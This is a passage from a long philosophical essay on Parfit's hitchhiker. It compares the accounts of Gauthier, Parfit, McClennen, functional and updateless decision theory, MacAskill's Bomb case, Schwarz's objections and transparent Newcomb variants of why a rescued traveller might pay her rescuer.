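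The hitchhiker's real stakes lower the requirement much further. With Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, a paid rescue is worth 0.999 of a free one, and being left behind is worth 0. She does better as a payer if *s*/*q* exceeds 1/0.999, or about 1.001. If the driver judges payers and refusers equally well, the break-even accuracy is again 0.50025. So the hitchhiker's case meets the first part of Gauthier's argument more easily than his own examples do.

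The requirement that agreements be roughly fair could still cause her trouble. If a driver demanded $900,000, he would take most of the gain from the rescue, and a constrained maximiser might not be disposed to keep such an agreement. An observant driver would then leave her to die, although she would much rather pay and live.

### The bomb and the coconut

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit accepts that it can be rational to become trustworthy, but denies that this makes it rational to keep a promise when breaking it would be better for the person who made it. On the standard self-interest theory, the hitchhiker should become someone who pays, if she can, because this gets her rescued, even though it will be irrational to pay once she is in town.

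Parfit tests Gauthier's view using threats, because promises attract sympathy for reasons that have nothing to do with self-interest. He imagines that he and one other person are on a desert island, and that both are transparent. His companion becomes disposed to carry out her threats, and tries to make him her slave by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. He can keep his freedom only by becoming disposed to ignore threats, so he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut.

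He had good reason to expect that ignoring threats would be best for him. If an act is rational whenever it expresses a disposition acquired for such a reason, he should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion, replying in *Morals by Agreement* that "we are unmoved".

Gauthier later weakened his position in an essay for the collection *Reading Parfit* (1997). He required people to stick to a disposition only as long as they had reason to believe that acquiring it had benefited them on the whole. The islander no longer has reason to believe this once he hears the threat, so he may hand over the coconut.

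In Parfit's next version of the story, the islander knows that his disposition once saved his life by stopping him from obeying an order that would have killed him. Acquiring the disposition has made his life go better, even if it now kills him, so on Gauthier's revised view he should keep the coconut and die after all. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed, and that the islander will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Gauthier must agree that it would now be rational for the islander to try to lose the disposition. Parfit argues that nobody can defend an act just by saying that it expresses a disposition that it would be irrational to keep.

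Gauthier could avoid these results by requiring that the disposition benefit the agent at the time she acts. But he would then lose his defence of keeping promises, because trustworthiness benefits people while they are negotiating agreements but often not while they are keeping them. Sometimes people do both at once, as when a trader pays one supplier while bargaining with the next. The hitchhiker never does, since she makes only one agreement.

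| When an act that expresses a disposition is rational | First coconut case | The disposition once saved his life | The hitchhiker in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acquired it because she reasonably expected to benefit | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Pay |
| She still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life better | Hand it over | Refuse and die | Pay |
| She has reason to believe that having it now is making her life better | Hand it over | Hand it over | Keep the money |

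None of these tests implies both that the islander should save his life in every version and that the hitchhiker should pay. Anyone who wants both results has to find a difference between the two cases.

Parfit considers the reply that a trustworthy person cannot break her promise, so it makes no sense to say that she rationally should. He answers with an islander who dies because he cannot bring himself to hand over the coconut. The strength of the islander's disposition may excuse him from some kinds of criticism, but it doesn't make his death a rational choice. Similarly, a hitchhiker whose hand went to the money against her will might be excused from some criticism, but that wouldn't make paying a rational choice.

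### Whether useful madness is rational

Another of Parfit's cases, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling, is about a disposition nobody would want for long. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. While he waits for the robber to leave, he beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

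Gauthier replied that these acts were good for the man, because they convinced the robber that he was immune to threats. Parfit therefore supposes that the robber saw the man take the drug and knows what it does. The acts now achieve nothing, but they still express a disposition that is saving his family, so on Gauthier's view they are rational. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. A hitchhiker's payment is less strange, but it also comes too late to influence the driver, who formed his opinion of her in the desert.

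Gauthier had several reasons for accepting such conclusions. In his original argument, he began with the standard self-interest theory, claimed that people would do better if they believed his theory instead, and concluded that his theory was true. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's objection that the two theories conflict, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, then its implication that people should believe Gauthier's theory is no evidence that Gauthier's theory is true.

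Gauthier later dropped the first step and argued for his theory directly, but he still relied on the benefits of accepting it. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful even if it is false. He takes Gauthier's own example of a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality, and imagines it rewarding the belief that only people called Bertie who wear a pink bow tie can act rationally. Holding that belief might then be useful, but the belief would still be false. By the same reasoning, a hitchhiker might be lucky to believe that paying is rational even if she is wrong.

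Gauthier made a different argument in his work on nuclear deterrence. He held that if a policy is rational, the acts necessary to it cannot be irrational. The philosopher David Lewis had replied that it could be rational to intend to retaliate, because the intention might prevent an attack, even if it would not be rational to retaliate after deterrence had failed. Parfit agrees with Lewis. He thinks the country is protected by its intention, just as a trustworthy person gets into agreements because of her disposition. He regards the acts that follow, which are bad for the agent, as unwelcome side effects.

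This is harder to accept when the predictor is very accurate. A perfect predictor rescues the hitchhiker only if she will pay, so she can't be rescued without paying. Parfit can rightly reply that her payment still doesn't cause the rescue, but that won't satisfy someone who thinks causation is the wrong thing to look for.

Gauthier also complained that, on the standard theory, being rational could be a curse, as it is for the hitchhiker. Parfit doesn't regard this as an objection, because rewarding people for reasoning badly about facts would not make their reasoning good. Sobel similarly thinks a person might rationally want wealth even if she were sure that only people who don't want it ever get it. It might then be useful to stop wanting it, but that would not show that the desire was irrational.

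Parfit's cases are strong evidence against the general principle that an act is rational if it comes from a useful disposition. They are weaker evidence that the hitchhiker would be irrational to pay, because she may have some other reason to pay, of a kind that the madman and the islander lack.

### From dispositions to plans

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier proposed that a person should carry out a plan if she can still expect to do better by completing it than she would have done by never adopting it. The hitchhiker planned to accept the ride and then pay. She loses $1,000 if she completes the plan, but she would have died if she had never adopted it. So she should pay, even though she would do better still by abandoning the plan now.

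Gauthier used this test to separate promises from threats. If a country threatens to retaliate and its enemy attacks anyway, retaliating would leave the country worse off than if it had never made the threat. Under this test, the country should not retaliate, although Gauthier had earlier defended retaliation in such cases.

The later coconut case is still awkward if the islander's plan was to ignore all threats. He would have died earlier without that plan, so he still does no worse by completing it. But a defender of the hitchhiker can point out that her $1,000 pays for the rescue she benefited from. The islander would get nothing for his death, since his earlier escape did not depend on ignoring this particular threat. Treating each exchange as a separate plan would capture this difference, but the defender would then need a reason to divide plans this way other than that it gives the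 right answer about the coconut.

Gauthier had given up constrained maximisation by the time of *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), which argues that people acting rationally together should cooperate to bring about an agreed outcome, rather than each seeking the best reply to what the others do. They look for an outcome that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off, and that improves on what they would get if everyone made their own best reply. Hurley's review of Gauthier's collected papers, *Rational Deliberation*, quotes Gauthier as rejecting the "dogma that individual actions are rational only if maximizing".

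Suppose the driver spends $50 on fuel. If he leaves the hitchhiker behind, she loses her life and he gains nothing. If he takes her and she pays, she loses $1,000 and he gains $950, so both do better than if he had left her. But if he takes her and she keeps the money, that outcome is Pareto-optimal too, because making him better off would make her worse off. Pareto-optimality alone therefore gives her no reason to pay in town. The reason has to come from an agreement, which Gauthier's theory includes, but in Barta's story the traveller never makes an agreement with Omega.

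Hurley's account of the late papers suggests how an agreement could provide a reason. Gauthier compares morality with friendship. A true friend treats her friend's needs as reasons to act, and someone who acts only for her own benefit cannot have a true friend, even if friendship would benefit her. Similarly, a true cooperator treats her promise as a reason to keep it. Her own benefit is one of several sources of reasons, and she can use it to assess the practice of promising as a whole without assessing each promise that way.

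This position falls between the two explanations of why people pay. The hitchhiker no longer considers only survival and money when deciding what to do, but her reason for paying isn't that she values a kept promise as an outcome worth, say, $1,500. Gauthier's later work gives a good account of an honest person who pays. It is less clear that it gives the perfectly selfish hitchhiker a reason to pay, since she could ask why she should accept reasons that don't come from her own interests.

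### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a similar way of following plans in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He distinguished people by how they deal with a plan they will later be tempted to abandon. Myopic choosers adopt whichever plan looks best without asking whether they will carry it out. Sophisticated choosers predict what they will do later and adopt the best plan they expect to follow. Resolute choosers adopt the best plan and then follow it because they adopted it.

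A myopic hitchhiker plans to pay but would change her mind in town, so an observant driver refuses to take her. A sophisticated hitchhiker knows that she would change her mind, so she looks for a way to force herself to pay. If a passing lawyer could draw up an enforceable contract for $200, she would gladly buy it and spend $1,200 in all. Without a lawyer, she dies. A resolute hitchhiker decides to pay, gets the ride and pays $1,000. McClennen argues for being resolute because the resolute hitchhiker gets everything the sophisticated one wants without paying to bind herself.

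McClennen defends this by rejecting separability, the principle that someone partway through a plan should choose as if she had arrived in her present situation without one. At the cash machine, a hitchhiker who accepts separability considers only whether to lose $1,000 or lose nothing. McClennen thinks the hitchhiker may rationally give weight to the plan that brought her there.

An opponent will say that the plan is in the past and that only its remaining effects matter. McClennen can answer that a person who always reasons this way does worse by her own standards, at every stage, than one who doesn't. The resolute hitchhiker reaches town and pays $1,000, while the sophisticated one dies in the desert. Parfit could accept all this and still deny that it makes paying rational, since he already agrees that it is better to be the sort of person who pays. On McClennen's account, paying is more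 than a useful habit, because the hitchhiker has a reason to pay once she is in town, which is that paying completes the plan she chose. But someone who thinks that reasons to act must come from an act's effects has no more cause to accept this reason than to accept Gauthier's.

### Binding, and whether a bound person decides

Some philosophers avoid the problem by removing the later choice. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discuss this in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004), where binding means fixing one's own future acts. In one puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Each piece is worth taking, because one piece more or less never changes whether the total is infinite. If Eve decides about each piece separately, she takes them all and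 loses Eden. She would do much better if she could bind herself to take only the first thousand.

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reads these authors as concluding that ideally rational agents need a capacity for binding, and he has some sympathy with this. His own subject is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects you to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. If you could commit yourself, before the prediction, to taking only the closed box, you should. But Schwarz says this would turn your later self into an automaton that only carries out the plan, without deciding to take one box.

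His point applies to the hitchhiker. If she can bind herself in the desert, it is rational to do so, and she will then pay in town. Because she makes no decision at the cash machine, an observer who sees her hand over $1,000 learns nothing about what a rational person would decide to do there, just as he would learn nothing from an automatic bank transfer.

This makes binding a consistent solution for the selfish hitchhiker, but it is an odd description of ordinary people who pay. Someone who has promised a driver $1,000 can usually stop at the cash machine, think about keeping the money, and decide against it. McClennen's resolute chooser is more like this person, because the resolute chooser still deliberates and treats her plan as a reason. Schwarz would object that if she is really free to reconsider, she can't rationally decide to pay. MacIntosh similarly complains that a disposition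 she cannot drop gives her no reason to pay. He adds that if constrained maximisation is instead a new set of preferences, it no longer constrains anything.

Binding also has to happen in time. The hitchhiker in the usual story can bind herself while the driver is questioning her. Barta's traveller never gets the chance, so she would have to be bound before she knew she would need rescuing. Schwarz calls this pre-emptive binding, and reports that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn recommends it for Newcomb's problem.

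Schwarz doubts that this is always good advice. He imagines a second demon who offers the same two boxes, but puts $1,000,000 in the closed one only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes from this demon. People committed to taking one box in the original problem get $1,000 from him, and the others get $1,001,000. If predictions are perfect and a person meets each predictor once, a one-boxer gets $1,001,000 in total and a two-boxer gets $1,002,000. Someone who doesn't know which predictor she is likely to meet cannot say which disposition is better.

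A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that many people in ordinary life reward trustworthiness, while very few such demons exist. This is a good reply in the hitchhiker's case, because drivers who want $1,000 have an obvious reason to prefer passengers who will pay, and it is hard to see why a driver would rescue only people who would have cheated somebody else. Schwarz answered that such everyday examples may oversimplify what people want, because real people also care about each other, their integrity and doing the right thing. If so, people's values explain many everyday cases of trust better than any special way of choosing does.

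Schwarz also mentions the possibility that the hitchhiker, once in town, could ask what people who do well in her situation are disposed to do and then deliberately do it, rather than follow her plan blindly. He counts functional decision theory and Christopher Meacham's cohesive expected utility theory as approaches of this kind.

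## Decision theories that rank paying first

Gauthier's constrained maximiser hands over her money while admitting that she would do better to keep it. A selfish hitchhiker who follows functional decision theory (FDT) makes no such admission. At the cash machine, she uses the same self-interested values that made her want to live to rank paying above refusing, so she pays.

### How an FDT agent scores her options

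An agent who follows FDT treats her way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes in her beliefs, values and observations and returns an act. Similarly, a calculator takes in 6288 + 1048 and returns 7336. Another calculator on the far side of the world will also show 7336 if given the same sum, although neither machine affects the other. Both displays depend on the same function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. If both calculators are pink, that is only a coincidence, since painting one green would leave the other pink.

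The driver's prediction depends on the hitchhiker's function too. In the desert she works out what she would do in town, and he reads the answer in her face. Her function therefore runs on the same question twice, once in the desert and once at the cash machine. She can't sensibly imagine it returning "pay" the first time and "refuse" the second, just as she can't imagine 6288 + 1048 having a different sum next week. The driver may misread her face, so his prediction is only 99% reliable.

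An FDT agent standing safely in town asks what would happen if her decision function returned "pay" in that situation. The driver would almost certainly have rescued her, whereas if it returned "refuse" he would almost certainly have left her to die. Her expected loss is $10,990 if it returns "pay" and $990,000 if it returns "refuse", the same as for payers and refusers in the desert. She still uses these figures at the cash machine, so she pays.

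She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her choice changing while an accurate prediction of that choice stays the same, as a CDT agent does when she imagines refusing to pay a driver who has correctly predicted her choice. She doesn't believe that her payment sends a signal back in time.

### Why arriving in town changes nothing

Whether the hitchhiker considers the risk of dying in the desert depends on how she uses her observation that she is in town. Considering that risk may seem absurd, because she knows she has already been rescued.

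| Theory | How she scores paying |
|---|---|
| EDT | Expected utility, given that she is in town and that she pays |
| CDT | Expected utility, given that she is in town, if she changes her act to "pay" and everything it doesn't cause stays the same |
| FDT | Expected utility if her function returns "pay" for the input "in town" |

EDT and CDT agents take it as fixed that they are in town, so refusing saves $1,000 in every scenario they consider. An FDT agent treats being in town as the input to her decision function. She uses it to identify which of the function's outputs she is choosing, but not to rule out scenarios in which the driver left her behind.

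So when she imagines refusing, she mostly imagines being left in the desert, where she never gets the chance to refuse. She still knows that she is in town. Yudkowsky and Soares compare these imagined scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which an agent uses to weigh her options without believing what they describe. If you asked her what would have happened if she had been going to refuse, she would say that she would probably be dead.

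An EDT agent who foresaw all this would pay for a blindfold and wear it until she had paid the driver, because she does worse if she can see where she is. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a theory seriously flawed if its followers can expect to do worse by learning more. An FDT agent doesn't need the blindfold, because she pays the driver whether or not she can see.

EDT and FDT also differ in which correlations they count. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both lung cancer and a love of smoking. On the usual reading, an EDT agent who would enjoy smoking abstains, because taking it up would be bad news about her health. An FDT agent smokes, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on her decision procedure. A blindfolded EDT agent and an FDT agent would both pay the driver, but the EDT agent pays because paying is good news, and the FDT agent pays because the driver's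 prediction depends on her decision procedure.

### Means that are not causes

Yudkowsky and Soares list Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* (2006) among the works that anticipated FDT. Drescher argued that an act can be a means to an end without causing it. Turning a key causes a car to start, but what matters to a person choosing is that the car will start if she turns the key and won't if she doesn't. A link of this kind can exist without causation. A driver who predicts well enough rescues the hitchhiker if she is going to pay and leaves her if she isn't. On Drescher's view, paying is therefore a means to being rescued, even though the rescue comes first.

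Drescher also suggested that people recognize these links through moral feeling. Hardly anyone at a cash machine thinks about functions and predictions, but many people would feel that they owed the driver his money. If Drescher is right, that feeling is how they recognize, without reasoning it out, that the payment and the rescue are linked.

This makes it harder to choose between the two explanations. On the payoff explanation, the same feeling is a drawback of refusing, which she weighs against $1,000. On Drescher's account, it is closer to a perception of the non-causal link between her paying and her rescue, and she could have it while caring only about herself. The two accounts differ on what she would feel if she learned that the driver would have rescued her whatever he had predicted. A perception of the link should then fade, while gratitude should if anything grow. But people also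 feel bound to repay lenders who never considered whether they would be repaid, so moral feeling can't track such links very exactly.

### Choosing as her earlier self would have chosen

Under two related theories, the hitchhiker should do what she would earlier have bound herself to do. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on LessWrong in 2009, and the philosopher Christopher Meacham described cohesive decision theory in 2010. In both, the agent ranks policies, each of which assigns an act to every situation she might meet. She picks the policy that looks best given what she believed before she knew which situation she would be in, then does what it assigns to her actual situation.

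Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, gives Meacham's formula for the value of a strategy *S*, which is his term for such a policy:

CoEU(*S*) = Σ ic(*w* : *S*) × u(*w*)

Here u(*w*) is the utility of a possible world *w*, and ic(*w* : *S*) is the agent's initial probability for *w* on the supposition that she follows *S*. Meacham uses the colon so that the supposition can be either causal or evidential.

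Suppose she initially thought she had a one-in-a-million chance of ever being stranded with a driver like this one. A strategy that includes paying in town is then better than an otherwise identical strategy that doesn't by a millionth of $979,010, or about 98 cents. The rarity makes the advantage small but doesn't reverse it, so she pays.

Greene points out that McClennen's resolute chooser needs to have made an actual plan, whereas Meacham's agent needs only a hypothetical one. Barta's traveller never had a chance to plan, so a resolute chooser in her position would keep the cent. An agent who follows Meacham's theory would hand it over, because she would have chosen to if she had considered the matter beforehand.

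Greene thinks Meacham changed the wrong thing. Meacham has the hitchhiker decide from her initial beliefs, which sets aside her later evidence, but her trouble comes from timing, since the driver judges her before she chooses. Greene would have her follow the plan that was best at the beginning, a rule he calls inceptive maximisation.

All of these theories keep the hitchhiker's values self-interested, so they explain paying by a different way of deciding. A follower of UDT can admit that refusing is better by $1,000 according to her present beliefs, which an FDT agent denies. She pays anyway because she doesn't choose by those beliefs. It is fair to ask why she should defer to an earlier self who knew less.

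### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill (2019) takes up that question in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* with a case he calls Bomb. The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. She can see a bomb in the left box, and if she takes that box she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her to predict her choice, and would put a bomb in the left box only if it predicted that she would take the right one. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. It left a note saying it had predicted that she would take the right box.

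An FDT agent takes the left box. If her decision function returned "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not planted the bomb, and she would have saved $100. As a policy, taking the right box costs about $100, while taking the left box carries an expected loss of one trillion-trillionth of whatever she would lose by burning to death. The left box is therefore the better policy unless that loss exceeds the equivalent of 10²⁶ dollars. This result depends on the predictor's tiny error rate. If her life were worth $1,000,000 to her and the predictor erred once in ten thousand times, the two policies would be about equally good.

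MacAskill thinks this is absurd because she can see the bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of her situation and of what each act will bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. Under this principle, she should pay the $100 and live.

But by the same principle, a selfish hitchhiker should refuse to pay. Once in town, she is certain that paying will cost her $1,000 and refusing will cost her nothing. Nobody can consistently use Guaranteed Payoffs against FDT and also hold that this hitchhiker should pay.

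In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Abram Demski defends the FDT agent's choice by appealing to UDT. He argues that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by how it does across everything that could have happened. Out of a trillion trillion people who would take the left box, on average only one sees a bomb in it, and the others save $100 each.

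MacAskill had already replied to an earlier version of this argument. In his example, you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. He says it would be silly to choose avocado because it looked better before you tasted them. Demski answers that policies can take new information into account. Before tasting either, you would already have thought it best to eat whichever you turned out to prefer. UDT differs from ordinary learning only in special cases, such as when a predictor's response to your policy affects what you see.

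Another commenter asked what the simulated person saw. If she saw an empty left box, the prediction was about a different situation, and the real person can take the right box without making the prediction wrong. The case counts against FDT only if the predictor simulated her seeing the bomb.

Demski's defence is consistent, but I doubt that many people who would pay the driver would also burn to save $100 that they can no longer save. One difference is that the hitchhiker got her life in return for her money, while the woman with the boxes gets nothing for burning. An FDT agent gives that difference no weight of its own. If people are responding to it, their reason for feeling that the hitchhiker should pay is not FDT's.

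### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

Scoring refusal also poses a technical difficulty. If the hitchhiker's function returns "pay" when she is in town, it does so as a matter of logic. To score refusing, she has to suppose that the same function returns "refuse", which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, complains that nobody has explained how to do this. Mathematicians accept that anything follows from a contradiction, so by their standard the supposition implies both that the driver leaves her in the desert and that he takes her to town.

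Schwarz also worries that if an agent makes such a supposition, her degrees of belief will no longer be probabilities. The agent would presumably stay certain of basic arithmetic while rejecting something it implies, namely that the function returns "pay". This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as ordinary expected-utility maximisation with a different way of filling in the probabilities.

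Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks an account of what would follow if a function returned a different output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) also leaves this to future work. Yudkowsky and Soares note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though its falsehood may be a contradiction. They add that the hitchhiker only has to work out how the driver's prediction would differ, and that people answer questions like this all the time. The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect, because they don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, whereas a hitchhiker who has followed the argument for FDT already knows what her function returns.

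Schwarz suggests an easier supposition, "I am the kind of agent who refuses in this situation." This is possible, since some people do refuse. If she were that kind of agent, her face would have looked different in the desert and the driver would probably have left her there. Demski says that UDT also needs no impossible suppositions in problems that we can lay out as a tree of one agent's possible moves and their chances. The hitchhiker's story is close to this, because it states how often the driver is right about payers and refusers. So the difficulty is a bigger problem for FDT as a general theory than for the verdict that she should pay.

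MacAskill adds that there may be no fact about which systems compute the same function. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means the opposite of ours, and different functions if it means the same, but nothing inside the machines determines which meaning it has.

MacAskill notes that many predictors don't run anything like the agent's procedure. Suppose a driver gives lifts only to Scots, because Scots usually pay. A Scottish agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) would treat this as a mere correlation and keep her money. That seems right for a selfish agent, since a Scot who refuses to pay gets a lift as reliably as one who pays. The case is harder if the driver looks up the agent's record of repaying debts, because the agent made those payments by reasoning somewhat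 as she does now. MacAskill objects that if a predictor's method gradually comes to resemble the agent's reasoning, a tiny change must at some point switch FDT's verdict.

### The reluctant father

Another of Schwarz's objections concerns people who share a decision theory without predicting each other. In his Procreation case, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable. He has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT agents didn't have children in this situation, he might not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all, so an FDT agent has the child.

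Suppose a childless life is worth 10 to him, a miserable one 4, and never existing 0. If his function returned "have a child", his father would have had him, and his life would be worth 4. If it returned "don't", he would get 10 if his father had him by accident anyway, and 0 otherwise. Having the child scores higher unless the chance of an accident is above 40%. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and has a life worth 10.

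A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the story undermines itself. The man's father and grandfather had children for the same reason, and there is no first ancestor for whom the reasoning makes sense. If every ancestor was certain to follow FDT, the family could never have begun. Schwarz answered that he never meant the link to be certain. The family could have started with someone who had children for another reason, so the regress doesn't remove the problem.

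The hitchhiker's case is different because the driver examined her, whereas the father didn't examine his son, who didn't exist yet. Under Schwarz's easier supposition, the son supposes only that he himself is the kind of person who doesn't have children, so his father's decision stays the same and he can remain childless. If the hitchhiker supposes that she is the kind of person who refuses to pay, the driver's prediction changes. A theory that used this supposition would still tell her to pay. But it would no longer tell her to cooperate with a stranger who merely reasons as she does, which is one of the results Yudkowsky and Soares wanted.

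### Treating FDT as a theory of commitment

MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares conflate which act is right with which decision procedure is best to have. He prefers to apply CDT to both questions, which brings him close to Parfit's position on the hitchhiker.

Another proposal keeps FDT's advice but drops the claim that following it is rational choice. It treats FDT, UDT and cohesive decision theory as accounts of commitment. Everyone agrees that the hitchhiker should bind herself to pay if she can. So she might make one general commitment today, long before she is stranded in the desert, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The three theories would then be attempts to work out what this commitment covers, and would no longer compete with CDT. Even a CDT agent has a reason to make the commitment, since people may try to predict her later.

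Her acts would then nearly always match those of an FDT agent, except when Omega examined her before she made the commitment. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent who could rewrite her way of deciding would still use CDT in problems already under way, because the change would come too late to affect the predictions already made. She would therefore keep Omega's cent, while an FDT agent would pay it.

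The proposal explains why she pays without impossible suppositions, and nobody has to call burning to death rational. But it largely turns these theories back into constraints. The committed hitchhiker agrees that she would be better off keeping the money, and pays because of her commitment. Like the rule-keeper, she still needs a reason to stick to the rule once it has secured her rescue. She might say that she would hate to betray her earlier self, but then refusing is worse for her than the stated payoffs imply, and her payoffs are enough to explain why she pays.

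Yudkowsky and Soares reject this division. They think that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had committed to it. They also doubt that CDT can be the right theory of rational choice if, by its own standard, people should stop using it as soon as they can. Parfit would not accept this last point, since he thinks a theory can be true even if it is better not to follow it.

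### How this differs from constrained maximisation

Schwarz says that FDT closely resembles Gauthier's theory, and both lead the hitchhiker to pay because payers do better. But Gauthier asks whether the hitchhiker's disposition is useful and then defends the acts that express it, while an FDT agent asks what depends on her choice in this situation. This difference can matter even when the disposition is the same.

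On Gauthier's original view, Parfit's islander had to ignore his companion's threat, keep the coconut and die. FDT lets him hand it over if he can tell that his companion isn't acting on any prediction of his response, because giving in to threats of this kind wouldn't have brought him more of them. FDT also gives the man who took the drug no reason to beat his children, because the robber's decision doesn't depend on a prediction that he will. The hitchhiker's case is different because the driver's decision does depend on a prediction that she will pay. Gauthier's general principle about useful dispositions leaves out this difference. FDT can still recommend a deadly act, however, such as taking the left box in Bomb.

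FDT also changes the disagreement with Parfit. When arguing against Gauthier, Parfit could accept that paying was the worse act for the hitchhiker and ask how a useful disposition could make it rational. An FDT agent denies that paying is the worse act. To answer her, Parfit would have to defend the assumption that only an act's causal effects determine which choice is better for her.

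## Omega's problems without a promise

If people pay the driver out of honesty or gratitude, they should lose the urge to pay when there is nobody to be honest with or grateful to, but the urge should remain if they pay because they decide as an FDT agent does. Several thought experiments, most of them about Omega, remove motives like honesty and gratitude a few at a time.

### A cent for a life

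The dying traveller in *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* makes no promise, so she cannot be paying to keep her word. Guilt about disappointing Omega doesn't explain much either, because Omega predicts perfectly and never expects a cent it won't get. She might feel guilty if she imagined refusing while Omega still expected the money, but that situation can't occur. She is also unlikely to pay out of concern for Omega's welfare, since it is hard to see what Omega would do with a cent.

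The remaining explanation is gratitude, which could easily explain paying such a tiny price. In the simplified version of Rabin's model, she would pay even if she rated Omega's kindness at only 0.01 out of 1, as long as repaying complete kindness was worth a little over $1 to her.

The traveller may have reason to doubt that Omega was kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gratitude*, most philosophers think that we owe gratitude only to someone who helped us intentionally. Weiss and Simmons also require the helper to have given something up or taken a risk, and Omega may have done neither. Weiss adds that the helper must not be trying to gain standing to demand something in return, because the help would then be a sort of loan. The traveller never agreed to a loan, so she doesn't owe the cent as a debt either. By these standards she can be glad to be alive without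 owing Omega gratitude, and being glad gives her no reason to send the cent to Omega in particular.

But these are conditions for gratitude to be appropriate. Gratitude can explain her payment even if it is inappropriate, as long as she feels it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a prospector who finds gold on a mountain and says he is grateful to the mountain, perhaps because he half thinks of it as a person. Omega is much more like a person than a mountain is, so she could feel grateful to Omega too.

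Barta objects that a survivor who values Omega's gain needs an extra item in her utility function. He thinks no such addition is needed if she decides in a way that passes Omega's test, since any survivor must do that. This is a good objection to positing a special fondness for Omega, but it is weaker against gratitude. We already need gratitude to explain why people repay friends and write to the nurses who looked after them, so extending it to one more rescuer adds very little.

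To remove gratitude as a motive, suppose that the rescuer is a machine whose builders died long ago. It patrols the desert, scans travellers, and takes to hospital only those it predicts will later put $1,000 into a slot that leads to a furnace. The price is $1,000 again because people might drop a cent into a slot for almost any reason. Nobody has been kind to the traveller, and nobody is waiting for the payment or gains from it. An FDT agent would pay the machine as readily as she would pay the driver, but some people who feel strongly that they should pay the driver might well walk past the slot.

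### Two full boxes

The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Drescher, is much like the case of the machine. It is Newcomb's problem with both boxes open to view. Box A contains $1,000, and the predictor put $1,000,000 in box B only if it predicted that you would leave box A behind if you saw that both were full. You see that both are full. You can take both boxes and get $1,001,000, or take only box B and get $1,000,000.

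Yudkowsky and Soares call this choice precisely equivalent to the hitchhiker's, and the payoffs support them:

| What happens | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor helps and you give up $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The predictor helps and you keep the $1,000 | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| The predictor doesn't help | −$1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Each figure for the boxes is $1,001,000 higher than the corresponding figure for the hitchhiker. Adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change which choice has the higher expected utility. If the predictor is 99% accurate, someone disposed to leave the $1,000 behind can expect $990,010, and someone disposed to take both boxes can expect $11,000.

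CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, just as they refuse to pay the driver, and an FDT agent leaves the $1,000. People's opinions are less consistent. Yudkowsky and Soares report that many people think paying the driver is the rational choice, but that the most common view is that you should take both transparent boxes. They say some philosophers hold both opinions but don't say how many.

They suggest two possible reasons. One is that the hitchhiker's story draws attention to death in the desert, whereas the boxes draw attention to the money. The other is that the hitchhiker's story has moral overtones, because refusing to pay would betray someone who saved her life. Either way, they conclude that we shouldn't put much faith in intuitions that depend so heavily on how the problem is presented.

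However, the two problems are equivalent only for someone who cares about nothing except the stated payoffs. For anyone else, the moral difference is more than presentation. A woman who would rather lose $1,000 than break her word pays the driver, but she has made the predictor no promise, so she loses nothing by taking both boxes. She can follow CDT in both cases and give the two answers that some philosophers give. If the payoff explanation is right, we should expect this split.

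The vividness of the desert is a less convincing reason for the split. By the time the hitchhiker chooses, she is safe and looking at her money, much like the person looking at the boxes. People also usually mind handing over money they own more than passing up money they have never had, so they should find it easier to leave $1,000 in a box than to withdraw it from a cash machine and give it away. The reported pattern is the opposite.

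An experimenter could separate the two suggestions by changing the boxes. If people became willing to leave the $1,000 when box B held the only dose of a medicine they needed to survive, the thought of dying would seem to matter. Or the predictor might be a poor woman who has put her life savings in box B for you and keeps whatever you leave in box A. If people left the $1,000 only for her, moral feeling would be the better explanation. As Arbital notes, Omega's motives are also stranger than the driver's, and someone who suspects a trick may prefer to take all the money she can see.

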